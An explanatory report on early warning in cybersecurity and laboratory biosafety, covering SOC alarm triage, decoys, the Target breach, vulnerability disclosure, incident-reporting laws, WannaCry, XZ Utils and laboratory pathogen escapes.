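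The study records what analysts believe about their alarms rather than counting the alarms. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and managers, and most of the centres were in Britain and in the security industry. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) came closer to measuring performance. They showed 12 employees of one SOC real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each indicated a real security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. This could slow the response, because a manager who receives an alarm without a sound reason may have to check it again.

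If the analyst thinks the alarm is real, she escalates it to someone who can act. Many companies hire an outside security operations centre. An analyst at one such centre told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team could notify customers but had no authority to shut down their communications. Another interviewee said that analysts in this position send customers too many alarms because they are afraid of leaving one out. The customer then has to sort them again. In-house analysts can reach a decision-maker more directly. At one company, an analyst with a doubtful alarm could turn to the manager sitting a metre away.

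The usual first action is to isolate the machine by cutting its connections to everything except investigators' tools. Staff can reverse this within minutes if the alarm was false. Isolation doesn't remove an intruder from other machines, and he can still use the clerk's password until someone resets it. Security software can isolate machines or delete malicious files automatically, but Alahmadi and colleagues report that most SOCs avoid automatic action that could interrupt business, because they have seen so many false alarms.

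### Decoys

A decoy is something that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks like a useful server but does no work. A planted credential is a false password or access key, left where an intruder would look for one, that raises an alarm when someone tries it. In the earlier example, the intruder might find a file on the clerk's laptop that appears to contain an administrator's password. The clerk has no reason to use that password, so trying it would raise an alarm however well the intruder imitated her.

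A decoy avoids most of the base-rate problem because the millions of legitimate events that cause false alarms in an ordinary detector almost never touch it. Its alarms are therefore rare and credible. Suppose a firm has three intrusions a year, two of which touch a decoy, and curious employees and automatic inventory scans set off four more alarms. Two of the six alarms are real. If each takes half a day to investigate, the firm spends three days a year on them and can treat every one as urgent.

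In this example the firm still misses one intrusion in three. A decoy detects only intruders who explore, so it may miss someone who goes straight to the data he wants. It also raises no alarm until the intruder is inside. An experienced intruder may recognise a poorly made decoy, and a convincing one needs upkeep. Decoys therefore work best alongside other detectors.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

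Dwell time is the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for cases of espionage and of North Koreans holding IT jobs at companies.

The victim organisation was the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. It learned of the intrusion from an outsider in 34% of cases, down from 43%, and from the attackers in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, 44% of victims learned of the attack from the attackers. A ransom note is a lagging indicator because it usually arrives after the criminals have done the damage. So in nearly half of all cases, the victim's own alarms either did not sound or did not lead anyone to the intruder before someone else revealed the intrusion.

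Mandiant attributes the rise in dwell time largely to an increase in long espionage and North Korean cases, and victims found more of the intrusions themselves, so the rise does not necessarily mean that detection got worse. The figures also exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the true typical dwell time may be longer.

Some attacks have become much faster. Criminals who specialise in breaking into networks often pass their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. The median time between entry and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. No analyst can triage an alarm in 22 seconds, although the second group still needs time to do its damage. Mandiant advises companies to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, which is hard to do given how many alerts analysts already receive. Isolating affected machines automatically would be one solution,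 at least for ordinary laptops, where a mistake would only briefly interrupt one employee's work.

### Triage by language models

Software might also do part of the analyst's work. *CORTEX* (2025) describes earlier systems that use analysts' past decisions to learn which alerts are harmless and close them. These systems reportedly reduce the workload while missing few attacks, but they may also learn to dismiss the kinds of alerts that analysts wrongly dismissed.

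Language models can instead examine the evidence behind each alert. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on two public sets of alerts. In the first set, which had 50 real alerts and 50 false ones, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified 48 of the real alerts and all of the false ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified all of the real alerts and 46 of the false ones. In the second set, which had 5 real alerts out of 35, each model missed one real alert.

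These results are encouraging, but the share of real alerts in the tests was far higher than in most SOCs. Suppose 10 of a SOC's 1,000 alerts are real. At the error rates from the larger set, Claude would pass on all 10 along with about 79 false alerts, so 11% of what reached the analysts would be real. That is much better than 1% and would save analysts most of the work. GPT-5 made no mistakes on 50 false alerts, but because the sample was small, its true error rate could be as high as about 6%. Between 14% and 100% of the alerts it passed on in this example could therefore be real. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

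A fixed set of evidence also makes the task easier than in a working SOC, where the analyst has to find the evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026) introduces a test in which a system starts from a single alert and must search a live SIEM before deciding. It argues that existing automated approaches have not reliably kept both missed attacks and unnecessary escalations low.

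### The Target breach

In late 2013, intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack. Its title refers to a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, in which an attacker must complete a series of steps and a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. The Senate staff relied on press reports and outside experts, and they wrote before Target had finished its own investigation.

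The intruders entered with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. The main events were as follows.

| Date in 2013 | What the intruders did | What happened at Target |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Entered the network | |
| 15–28 November | Tested card-stealing software on a few tills | Around the 28th, Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | Had infected most tills, and installed software to send the data out | A detection system from the company FireEye raised urgent alerts about the same server |
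| 2–3 December | Updated that software and began sending data out | FireEye's system raised more alerts |
| 12 December | Were still collecting stolen data | The Justice Department told Target about suspicious card activity |
| 15 December | Lost their foothold | Target confirmed the breach and removed most of the malware |

Observation, interpretation, the alarm threshold and the first transmission all worked. Finkle and Heavey's *Target declined to act on early alert of cyber breach* reports that Target's team in Bangalore received the FireEye alerts and sent them on. The chain failed at the security centre in Minneapolis, between verification and decision. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, based on interviews with more than 10 former employees, which found that Minneapolis did not react. But a Target spokeswoman said that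 the team had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Target missed important warnings before security breach*. Either nobody properly verified the alarm, as Bloomberg's account suggests, or the staff looked at it and made the wrong decision, as Target's does.

FireEye's software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to, so the response depended on the judgement of the staff in Minneapolis.

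Target had about two days between the first FireEye alerts and the first transfer of stolen data. When the Justice Department contacted the company on the evening of 12 December, it took three days to confirm the breach and clean nearly all its tills. At the same speed, a response that began on 30 November would have finished on 3 December, about a day after the transfers began and 12 days earlier than it did. That could have saved much of the data, though not all of it. The comparison is rough, since in December Target also had the government's information about suspicious card activity and help from outside investigators. But FireEye's system had identified the servers the data would go to, and blocking those would have taken much less time than cleaning every till.

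Target's defence was that the alerts look decisive only in hindsight. Mulligan told the senators that "with the benefit of hindsight" the company was asking whether different judgements might have led to a different outcome. The defence has some merit because, as with Pearl Harbor, everyone who has studied the case since has known which alerts to look at. The alerts carried the generic label "malware.binary", which did not refer to payment cards. The Senate staff acknowledge that analysts could have taken them for false positives if the system raised alerts often. The alerts also arrived on the Saturday after Thanksgiving, when taking a server offline could have been unusually expensive for a retailer.

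But the defence is weaker than the figure of a billion daily events suggests, because the analysts saw only a few hundred of them. FireEye's system had marked its alerts about the breach as urgent and repeated them over several days, and Symantec's software had flagged the same server. Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, quotes Bloomberg's judgement that the alarms should have been "impossible to miss". That may go too far, but judging it properly would require knowing how many equally urgent alerts the team received in those weeks and how many were false. The Senate staff don't give those figures.

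The staff only had to decide whether the server was worth examining, which did not require foreseeing the theft of 40 million card numbers. If a thorough check would have cost $10,000 and could have prevented half the losses from a $10 million theft, the cost-loss rule would have justified it even with 99% of such alerts being false. Nobody recognised the size of the attack because it was clear only in hindsight, but that is a poor excuse for leaving the server unexamined. Before the attack, Target could have written a rule that opened an urgent case whenever two separate products flagged the same server within three days, and that rule would have caught this case.

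## Warnings shared between organisations in cybersecurity

The retailer Target confirmed its breach only after the Justice Department had told it about suspicious card activity. Outsiders often see an attack before the victim does, and a victim can warn organisations that may be attacked next. But someone has to send the warning, and the recipient has to know whether to trust it. In 1988 the internet had no organisation for sending warnings that recipients knew they could trust.

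### The Morris worm and CERT/CC

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the usual estimate, which Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024) repeats, within 24 hours it had infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Morris and a friend soon sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but they sent it over the network that the worm was disabling. The appeals court that later upheld Morris's conviction noted that the message got through too late because the network was clogged.

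Two officials at DARPA helped engineers check fixes and pass them on. Six days later, according to Communications of the ACM, they sent the head of DARPA a confidential memo proposing a team on duty around the clock. The Computer Emergency Response Team, later renamed the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), opened at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November, 12 days after the worm's release. People now had one place to report problems, and those who received the team's warnings knew who had checked them. Many countries have since founded similar teams, usually called computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs).

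### Disclosing a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. Publishing it at once warns users, but also tells attackers about it before a fix exists. If the person who finds it tells only the manufacturer, users stay exposed until the manufacturer acts. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise between these two approaches. Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026) describes the Austrian version, which follows the usual steps.

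1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the manufacturer.
2. The manufacturer confirms it and prepares an update. If the manufacturer doesn't answer, or the discussion stalls, the national CSIRT can mediate. Finders who fear a lawsuit can report anonymously.
3. The parties agree on a publication date that fits the release of the update.
4. An authorised body, often the manufacturer itself, gives the flaw a CVE number (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.
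5. The manufacturer releases the update, the parties publish a description, and users install the update.

A deadline stops the manufacturer from delaying disclosure forever. CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days. A short deadline puts pressure on the manufacturer but may leave users with a public flaw and no fix.

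A flaw also gets harder to keep secret as more people learn of it. If 20 organisations know about it and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it before the update, the chance of a leak is about 33%. In the PHP2Shell case of 2026, information about two flaws became known before the updates were out, according to media reports cited by Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners.

Attackers may need only days, or in some cases minutes, to start exploiting a flaw after its disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), which covers a yearly assessment by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA. Yet 45% of the IT service providers in ENISA's survey took more than three months to install critical updates on critical systems, and these providers run systems for other organisations. Those 45% take many times longer to respond than the lead time they may have. ENISA expects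 AI to widen the gap by making flaws much faster to find, while people still need time to sort the reports and to write and test the fixes. Some providers may have to install updates automatically, at the risk of breaking their systems.

### Sector centres and the catalogue of exploited flaws

Organisations also share the traces that attacks leave behind. In the United States, much of this happens through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which industries began to set up after a presidential directive in 1998. Suppose a bank finds a malicious program on a cashier's computer and the internet address it sends data to. The bank passes both to the banking ISAC, whose analysts check them, remove the bank's name and send them to the other members. Those banks search their logs for the address and block it, using the first bank's lagging indicator as a leading indicator. Senders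 can also label a message with a colour to show how widely it may be shared, from red (only the people who receive it) to clear (anyone).

Retailers had no information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) of their own when intruders stole data from Target. The company joined the banks' ISAC in early 2014, and retailers founded their own that May.

Information sharing between peer organisations is still weak in Europe. ENISA's 2026 index gives the EU an average of 71.53 out of 100 for cybersecurity overall, but 26.30 for how well important organisations share information with their peers. ENISA wants more companies to join information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The index rates national policy and practice, so it can't show whether companies that share more suffer fewer attacks.

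The American catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities addresses an excess of warnings. About 40,000 new CVE numbers appeared in 2024, and no company can treat them all as urgent. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added fewer than 200 flaws to the catalogue that year. It lists a flaw only if there is evidence that attackers have used it and users can take a clear action in response. When CISA launched the catalogue in 2021, it also ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date, so they do not have to debate every entry. Requiring evidence of attacks delays the warning, so the first victims of a flaw get none from the catalogue.

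Later changes to an entry can matter too. CISA marks flaws that ransomware gangs are known to use, and organisations reportedly fix those 2.5 times faster than others. According to The Biggish, citing an analysis by the security company GreyNoise, CISA added this mark to 59 existing entries in 2025 without sending an alert. One of them had been in the catalogue for 1,353 days. A defender who had given the original entry low priority would have had to compare old and new copies of the catalogue to notice the change. GreyNoise has since published a feed that tracks these changes.

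### Notices sent to the organisation at risk

A national agency can also write directly to the organisation in danger. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a free service called Early Warning. An organisation registers its internet addresses, and the NCSC emails the organisation when those addresses appear in feeds of malicious activity or known weaknesses. Some of those feeds are not available elsewhere, according to Jerroms' *Could Early Warning from NCSC Help Your Defences Against Cyber Threats?* (2026).

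CISA sends two kinds of notice. The first tells an organisation that one of its systems has a flaw that ransomware gangs exploit. According to Campus Technology's *CISA's New Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot Helping Organizations Avoid Incidents* (2023), the notice gives the make and model of the device, its internet address, how CISA found the flaw and how to fix it. Recipients can email CISA to check that the sender is genuine.

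The second kind, the pre-ransomware notification, goes to an organisation after intruders have entered its network but before they have locked its files. CISA relies on tips from security researchers, infrastructure providers and threat intelligence companies (*JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability*, 2023). The intruders may lock the files within hours or days, so the notice has to reach someone who can act almost at once.

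The agencies themselves reported all of the following figures.

| Service | Period | Reported volume |
|---|---|---|
| UK Early Warning | NCSC review of 2025 | 316,343 alerts, 13,178 organisations enrolled |
| CISA pre-ransomware notices | January to March 2023 | More than 60 |
| CISA pre-ransomware notices | All of 2023 | More than 1,200 |
| CISA pre-ransomware notices | From the start to a later count | More than 4,300 |

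The British figures, which HSToday took from the NCSC's review, amount to an average of 24 alerts per organisation. They don't show how many alerts were correct or how many recipients acted. Britain has more than a million businesses with employees, so the service reaches at most about 1% of them. Ministers have written to the heads of leading companies asking them and their suppliers to register, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

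Cybersecurity Dive reports that in 2023 the American notices went to more than 150 healthcare organisations, among others, and that CISA shared 294 alerts with 27 partner countries. *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* (DeGrazia) gives a total of 4,300 notices and an estimate that they may have prevented $9 billion of damage, or about $2.1 million per notice. Both the total and the estimate come from a talk with David Stern, the official who ran the programme. If a third of the recipients would have caught the intruder anyway and another third received the notice too late, applying the same average to the remaining third would give $3 billion. Nobody can check the true proportions without a comparison group.

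One experiment on a different type of notice did have a comparison group. In April 2014, three weeks after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for systems that were still vulnerable. They emailed a randomly chosen half of the operators and waited to email the rest. About a week later, 39.5% of the first group had begun to fix the flaw, compared with 26.8% of those not yet emailed. This is good evidence that direct notices prompt action, although three in five operators who received one had not begun a fix.

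The American programme also depended on very few people. Rankiteo's *CISA’s Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative Faces Disruption After Key Staffer’s Departure* (2025) says that Stern was the only CISA employee who managed the notices, though it repeats a press report based on four unnamed sources. Stern left on 19 December 2025 after refusing a transfer to another agency. If the report is accurate, one personnel decision could have stopped the notices from reaching thousands of organisations.

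### Legal deadlines for reporting

Everything described so far is voluntary, except the order to federal agencies. Newer laws require victims and manufacturers to report within set deadlines, and legislators have since written similar deadlines into laws on AI incidents.

| | NIS2 (EU) | Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | CIRCIA (US, as proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operators of important services | Makers of software and connected devices | Most larger companies in 16 critical sectors |
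| What they report | Significant incidents | Flaws under active attack, and severe incidents | Substantial incidents and ransom payments |
| First report | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| Fuller report | 72 hours | 72 hours | When new information appears |
| Final report | One month after the fuller report | 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, one month after the fuller report for an incident | No fixed date |

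Reporting in stages lets an operator send a warning before it is certain what happened. Under NIS2, an EU directive on network security, the first message need only indicate whether the operator suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. The Luxembourg regulator ILR accepts this message even when the operator can't yet judge the impact and the incident may turn out to be insignificant, so a false alarm does the sender little harm.

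Article 23, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, also requires the authority to reply to the operator within 24 hours where possible, and to give guidance if the operator asks for it. The directive's recitals, in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, add that reporting must not take staff away from handling the incident. Other organisations may learn of the incident much later. ENISA describes summaries of anonymised data that national authorities send every three months. These are useful for spotting trends but arrive far too late to stop an attack under way.

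The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and manufacturers file their reports through a single platform. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the national CSIRT that receives a report must pass it without delay to its counterparts in the countries where the product is sold, and ENISA normally sees it at the same time.

Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that the deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware, which means reasonably certain after a first assessment. Even a dangerous flaw doesn't count unless someone is known to have exploited it. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the platform also can't yet accept voluntary reports of near misses. Such reports might reveal a weakness before it causes any damage.

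More than 50 security specialists objected to this part of the law in an open letter in 2023. They feared that government databases of unfixed flaws would attract spies and thieves, and that governments might use the flaws themselves. The final law addresses some of these concerns by covering only flaws that attackers already use and by allowing a CSIRT to delay passing on a report for security reasons. But the first report is still due within 24 hours, usually before a fix exists.

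The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but the Act's reporting duties are not yet in force. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, where it remained on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, and CISA could subpoena those that don't report, according to Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026).

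Companies that commented on the draft warned that its broad definition of an incident would flood CISA with minor reports, according to another article on Mondaq (2026). If one in ten of the 316,000 organisations filed a report each year, CISA would receive about 87 a day. That is manageable if software can group related reports, and CISA already asks victims to describe attacks in standard terms on its new voluntary form so that it can match them. If an analyst had to read each report from scratch, CISA would have the same problem as a security operations centre.

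None of these deadlines shortens the time it takes to notice an attack. With Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days, a victim that met the 24-hour deadline would report the attack on day 15. The victim's report mainly helps organisations that the attacker has not reached yet.

### WannaCry and XZ Utils

Microsoft released an update for a serious flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool that exploited the flaw. On 12 May, 59 days after the update, a ransomware worm called WannaCry used the same flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

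Britain's National Audit Office found that the worm disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in the National Health Service in England. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had told trusts to install the update in alerts on 17 March and 28 April, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had done so. The warning was early, specific and credible, and it went to people with the authority to act. Some trusts had practical reasons for delay, since an update can disrupt medical equipment and some machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. An organisation that takes three months to install critical updates, as many of the providers in ENISA's survey do, would still have needed another month when the worm struck.

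There was no official warning in the XZ Utils case. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became a maintainer, and hid a backdoor in a version released on 24 February 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer testing database software, noticed that remote logins to his machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, alerted Linux distributors and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release. The distributors quickly returned to older versions. The backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux, not the stable ones that most servers run.

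The number of people who had to respond largely explains the different outcomes. Tens of thousands of organisations each had to install the Windows update, and the worm could spread even if only some of them failed to do so. A few distributors could remove the backdoor for millions of users. Their response also took little effort, because an earlier version was ready to use and Freund had published enough detail for anyone to check his claim.

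Freund could find the cause only because he could examine the program, as supporters of open-source software point out. Critics reply that nobody else noticed for five weeks and that the delay he noticed was only half a second. On early warning, the critics have the better case. One lucky discovery is little evidence of how many similar backdoors remain hidden, and a more careful attacker might have caused no delay at all.

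### Does more sharing mean better defence?

Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told MeriTalk that "one organization's detection is another's protection". A warning protects its recipient only if the attacker tries the same thing on them, the warning arrives before the attack, and the recipient uses it. If the chances of these were, for example, 30%, 50% and 20%, the warning would prevent an attack 3% of the time. If recipients used 60% of warnings instead of 20%, the figure would rise to 9%. Sending twice as many warnings might double the benefit, but only if recipients still used the same share of them.

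Commercial feeds of attack indicators show how hard the first two conditions are to meet. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the feeds of two leading vendors. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators on average appeared in both feeds, and those appeared in one feed about a month after the other. Each vendor evidently sees a small part of what attackers do, which could be an argument for sharing more. It also means that a company can subscribe to an expensive feed and still miss most of the attacks that matter to it.

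Free riding is a problem too. A company that contributes pays for the staff time and risks embarrassment, while the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 organisations outside the federal government received indicators from the Department of Homeland Security's automated exchange, but only six contributed any. Any number of recipients can use the same information, so a few good contributors may be enough, but they can also leave. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the exchange had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one major contributor stopped sharing.

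Companies often say they would share more if they did not fear lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from liability when they share threat information under its rules. Congress has let the law lapse twice and then extended it only until 11 December 2026, as Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported on 23 November. The House has passed an extension to 2035, and 35 business associations support it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

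The associations argue that companies need legal certainty to share warnings quickly. This is plausible, since lawyers who are unsure of the law may hold up a warning for days, and the attack may be over by then. But the protection was fully in force in 2018, when only six organisations were contributing to the government's exchange, so fear of lawsuits can't be the main obstacle there. The associations also have an interest in legal immunity. A count of the warnings companies shared before, during and after the two lapses would be better evidence than the associations' letter.

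## Warning of infections and escapes from laboratories

Computers record much of what an intruder does, but a laboratory that handles dangerous microbes has no such record of a virus leaving in someone's lungs, so it has to infer an escape from other signs. These laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. At the top two, usually called high containment, staff work behind sealed doors and filters clean the air that leaves the building.

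### Signs inside the laboratory

A high-containment laboratory keeps its air pressure below that of the corridor, so air flows inwards when someone opens the door. If a fan fails and the pressure difference disappears, a sensor sounds an alarm. Other gauges compare the pressure on either side of the exhaust filters. A large difference suggests a clogged filter, and hardly any difference suggests a torn or missing one. At a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, workers removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours without one, and by the official count the escaping anthrax killed 66 people, according to Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

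Staff also count their stored vials and compare the total with their records. This can reveal a stolen or mislaid vial, but microbes multiply, so a thief could take a drop, grow more elsewhere and leave the count unchanged. Inventory checks also miss vials that aren't in the records. In 2014, workers moving a laboratory at the National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox virus.

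The remaining signs come from the staff. A worker who pricks a finger or sees a spill can file an exposure report. In a fever watch, people who work with a pathogen check their temperature and report any illness. Some laboratories also freeze a blood sample from each new employee. If a later sample contains antibodies that the first one lacked, the employee was infected between the two samples. Antibodies usually take a week or more to appear, so this test comes too late to stop that employee from infecting others, but it can expose a fault in the laboratory before it causes another infection.

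### Lead time from the incubation period

The incubation period is the time between infection and the first symptoms. During a SARS outbreak in Beijing in 2004, seven people caught the disease from other patients on dates that investigators could establish. They fell ill 5 to 11 days later (median 7), according to Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. People with SARS mostly infect others after they fall ill. In cases like these, a worker who reports an exposure immediately would therefore give the laboratory a lead time of at least five days to isolate him before he is likely to infect others. If he waits four days to report it, one day may be left. If nobody recognises the exposure, the first sign is his fever, which leaves no lead time. For diseases that spread before symptoms appear, such as COVID-19, the lead time is shorter than the incubation period.

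Two earlier SARS infections show how laboratory warnings get delayed. In December 2003 a military scientist in Taiwan found a leaking waste bag, cleaned up the spill badly because he was in a hurry, and then flew to a conference in Singapore. His laboratory had no procedure for reporting incidents. A student in Singapore, infected in August 2003, had no reason to report anything because he thought he was handling West Nile virus and did not know that his samples were contaminated with the SARS virus. Neither man infected anyone else. Investigators traced 84 contacts of the student and at least 74 of the scientist.

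A fever watch could have caught both infections, because it works even when nobody has noticed an exposure. The difficulty is that very few fevers come from infections caught at work. Suppose a laboratory has 200 staff who each have two fevers a year, and one of them catches an infection at work every ten years. Only 1 fever in 4,000 then comes from the laboratory. If isolating and testing each feverish employee costs $500, the laboratory spends $2 million for every infection it finds. That is little to spend on catching a virus that could start an epidemic, though it is a lot for ordinary bacteria.

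### What American laboratories must report

The United States keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or crops. A rule reproduced by CustomsMobile requires anyone who discovers the theft or loss of one to report it immediately by telephone, fax or email and to file a full form within seven days. It requires the same for a release, which means that someone was exposed at work or the agent got past the primary barriers, such as a safety cabinet. A release report must also include the number of people potentially exposed and the steps taken in response, according to FindLaw's *Notification of theft, loss, or release*.

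The Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which enforces these rules, received the following reports in 2024.

| Type of report | Number | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0 | |
| Loss | 9 | Eight record-keeping problems, and one item that the laboratory later recovered |
| Release | 273 | 231 exposures at work, and 42 events with minimal or no risk of exposure |

None of the 273 reported releases made anyone ill. Of the reports, 190 came from laboratories that were not registered to keep select agents, so the total is not a count of leaks from high-containment laboratories. In a typical case from an unregistered laboratory, a hospital technician opens a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learns later that it contained a listed bacterium. Laboratories gave medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people after releases, and 876 of them came from the unregistered laboratories.

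The figures also omit spills inside safety cabinets, which don't count as releases; exposures that nobody notices; and incidents with unlisted pathogens such as *Salmonella*, which the reporting duty doesn't cover. The reports are still useful as warnings, even though almost all are false alarms in the sense that nobody falls ill. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives 639 release reports for 2004 to 2010, of which 11 involved infections. None of the infected people died or infected anyone else. Watching an exposed worker for symptoms takes little effort, so even a chance of infection below 2% can easily justify it.

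### What published accidents can show

No country collects reports worldwide, so researchers have to search for published cases. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023), Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed and three specialist sources for reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. One type of *Salmonella* caused half of the infections, and 109 of those came from a single American outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories.

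Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections and 10 of the 16 escapes. Only one escape, at Pirbright in England, had a reported engineering cause, and the other five had no reported cause. Air-pressure and filter alarms would therefore have caught few of these accidents, although such alarms may be why engineering failures seldom become escapes.

The counts depend heavily on who publishes. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections and Africa for five, which probably reflects differences in reporting more than in safety. Blacksell and colleagues excluded exposures that did not lead to infection, so their review contains almost no near misses, and they warn that their data could be "the tip of the iceberg". Genetic evidence supports this warning. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* traces bacteria from rivers, food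 and patients to a strain that laboratories buy from commercial suppliers, and infers that it has escaped several times. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a later review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, covers 2000 to 2024 and includes 712 infections. Three more years can hardly explain such a large difference, so the total must also depend on how researchers search.

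Published cases also make a typical accident look more dangerous than it is. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues list 70 escapes since 1901, 80% of which infected people outside the laboratory. None of the 273 American releases in 2024 infected anyone outside the laboratory. The definitions differ, but harmless accidents are also rarely published. This affects any attempt to predict which incidents will turn out badly. The scores in *Modeling risk of inadvertent laboratory origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, 2025) separated fatal incidents from others fairly well (an area under the curve of 0.88) and large outbreaks less well (0.77). Both scores had low positive predictive value, so an official using them for triage would still face many false alarms.

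### Three escapes

In each of the following cases, people outside the laboratory raised the alarm, although people inside could have seen an earlier sign.

| | Beijing, 2004 | Pirbright, 2007 | Lanzhou, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First available sign | Two researchers ill in early February | Defective drains, described in a letter of July 2004 | Disinfectant past its expiry date, by late July |
| Who could see it | The institute and the researchers' doctors | The site's operators and the ministry | The vaccine plant's staff |
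| Where the alarm came from | A hospital that tested a sick nurse on 21 April | A cattle farmer on 2 August 2007 | A neighbouring research institute in November |
| Delay | About 11 weeks | About 3 years | At least 3 months |
| Harm | 11 people infected, one of whom died | 278 animals infected and 1,578 culled | 10,528 people tested positive |

Two researchers worked with SARS at China's National Institute of Virology in Beijing, and antibody tests during a later investigation showed that both had caught it. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues say that both had been in hospital in February and suggest that the institute may not have disclosed their cases. Testing them then would have alerted the institute to the infections seven weeks before the next worker fell ill.

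The most likely cause was a batch of virus that staff had treated with detergents and then used in an ordinary laboratory without checking that the treatment had killed it. The World Health Organization could not fully exclude other explanations, according to Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons*. If the untested batch was the cause, people in that laboratory were unknowingly handling live virus, and a routine test of each batch would have given the earliest warning.

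On 25 March a postgraduate student in the same laboratory, who was studying a different virus, developed a fever. She infected her nurse, who fell ill on 5 April. The nurse's doctors suspected pneumonia and then tuberculosis. They asked about contact with SARS patients, but nobody yet knew that the student was one. China had stopped its daily national reporting of SARS cases on 1 April. The positive test came 16 days after the nurse's first symptoms.

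The nurse caught the virus on about 31 March, so isolating the student within five days of her first fever would probably have prevented all seven infections that passed from person to person, including the one that killed her mother. Another researcher fell ill on 17 April. If the incubation period is at most 14 days, he caught the virus on 3 April or later, so closing the laboratory before then would have protected him too. After the alarm, officials quickly closed the institute, on 23 April, and quarantined 862 contacts, and the outbreak was soon over. Liang and colleagues recommend monitoring the health of laboratory staff and treating them at designated hospitals, where doctors would know what their patients work with.

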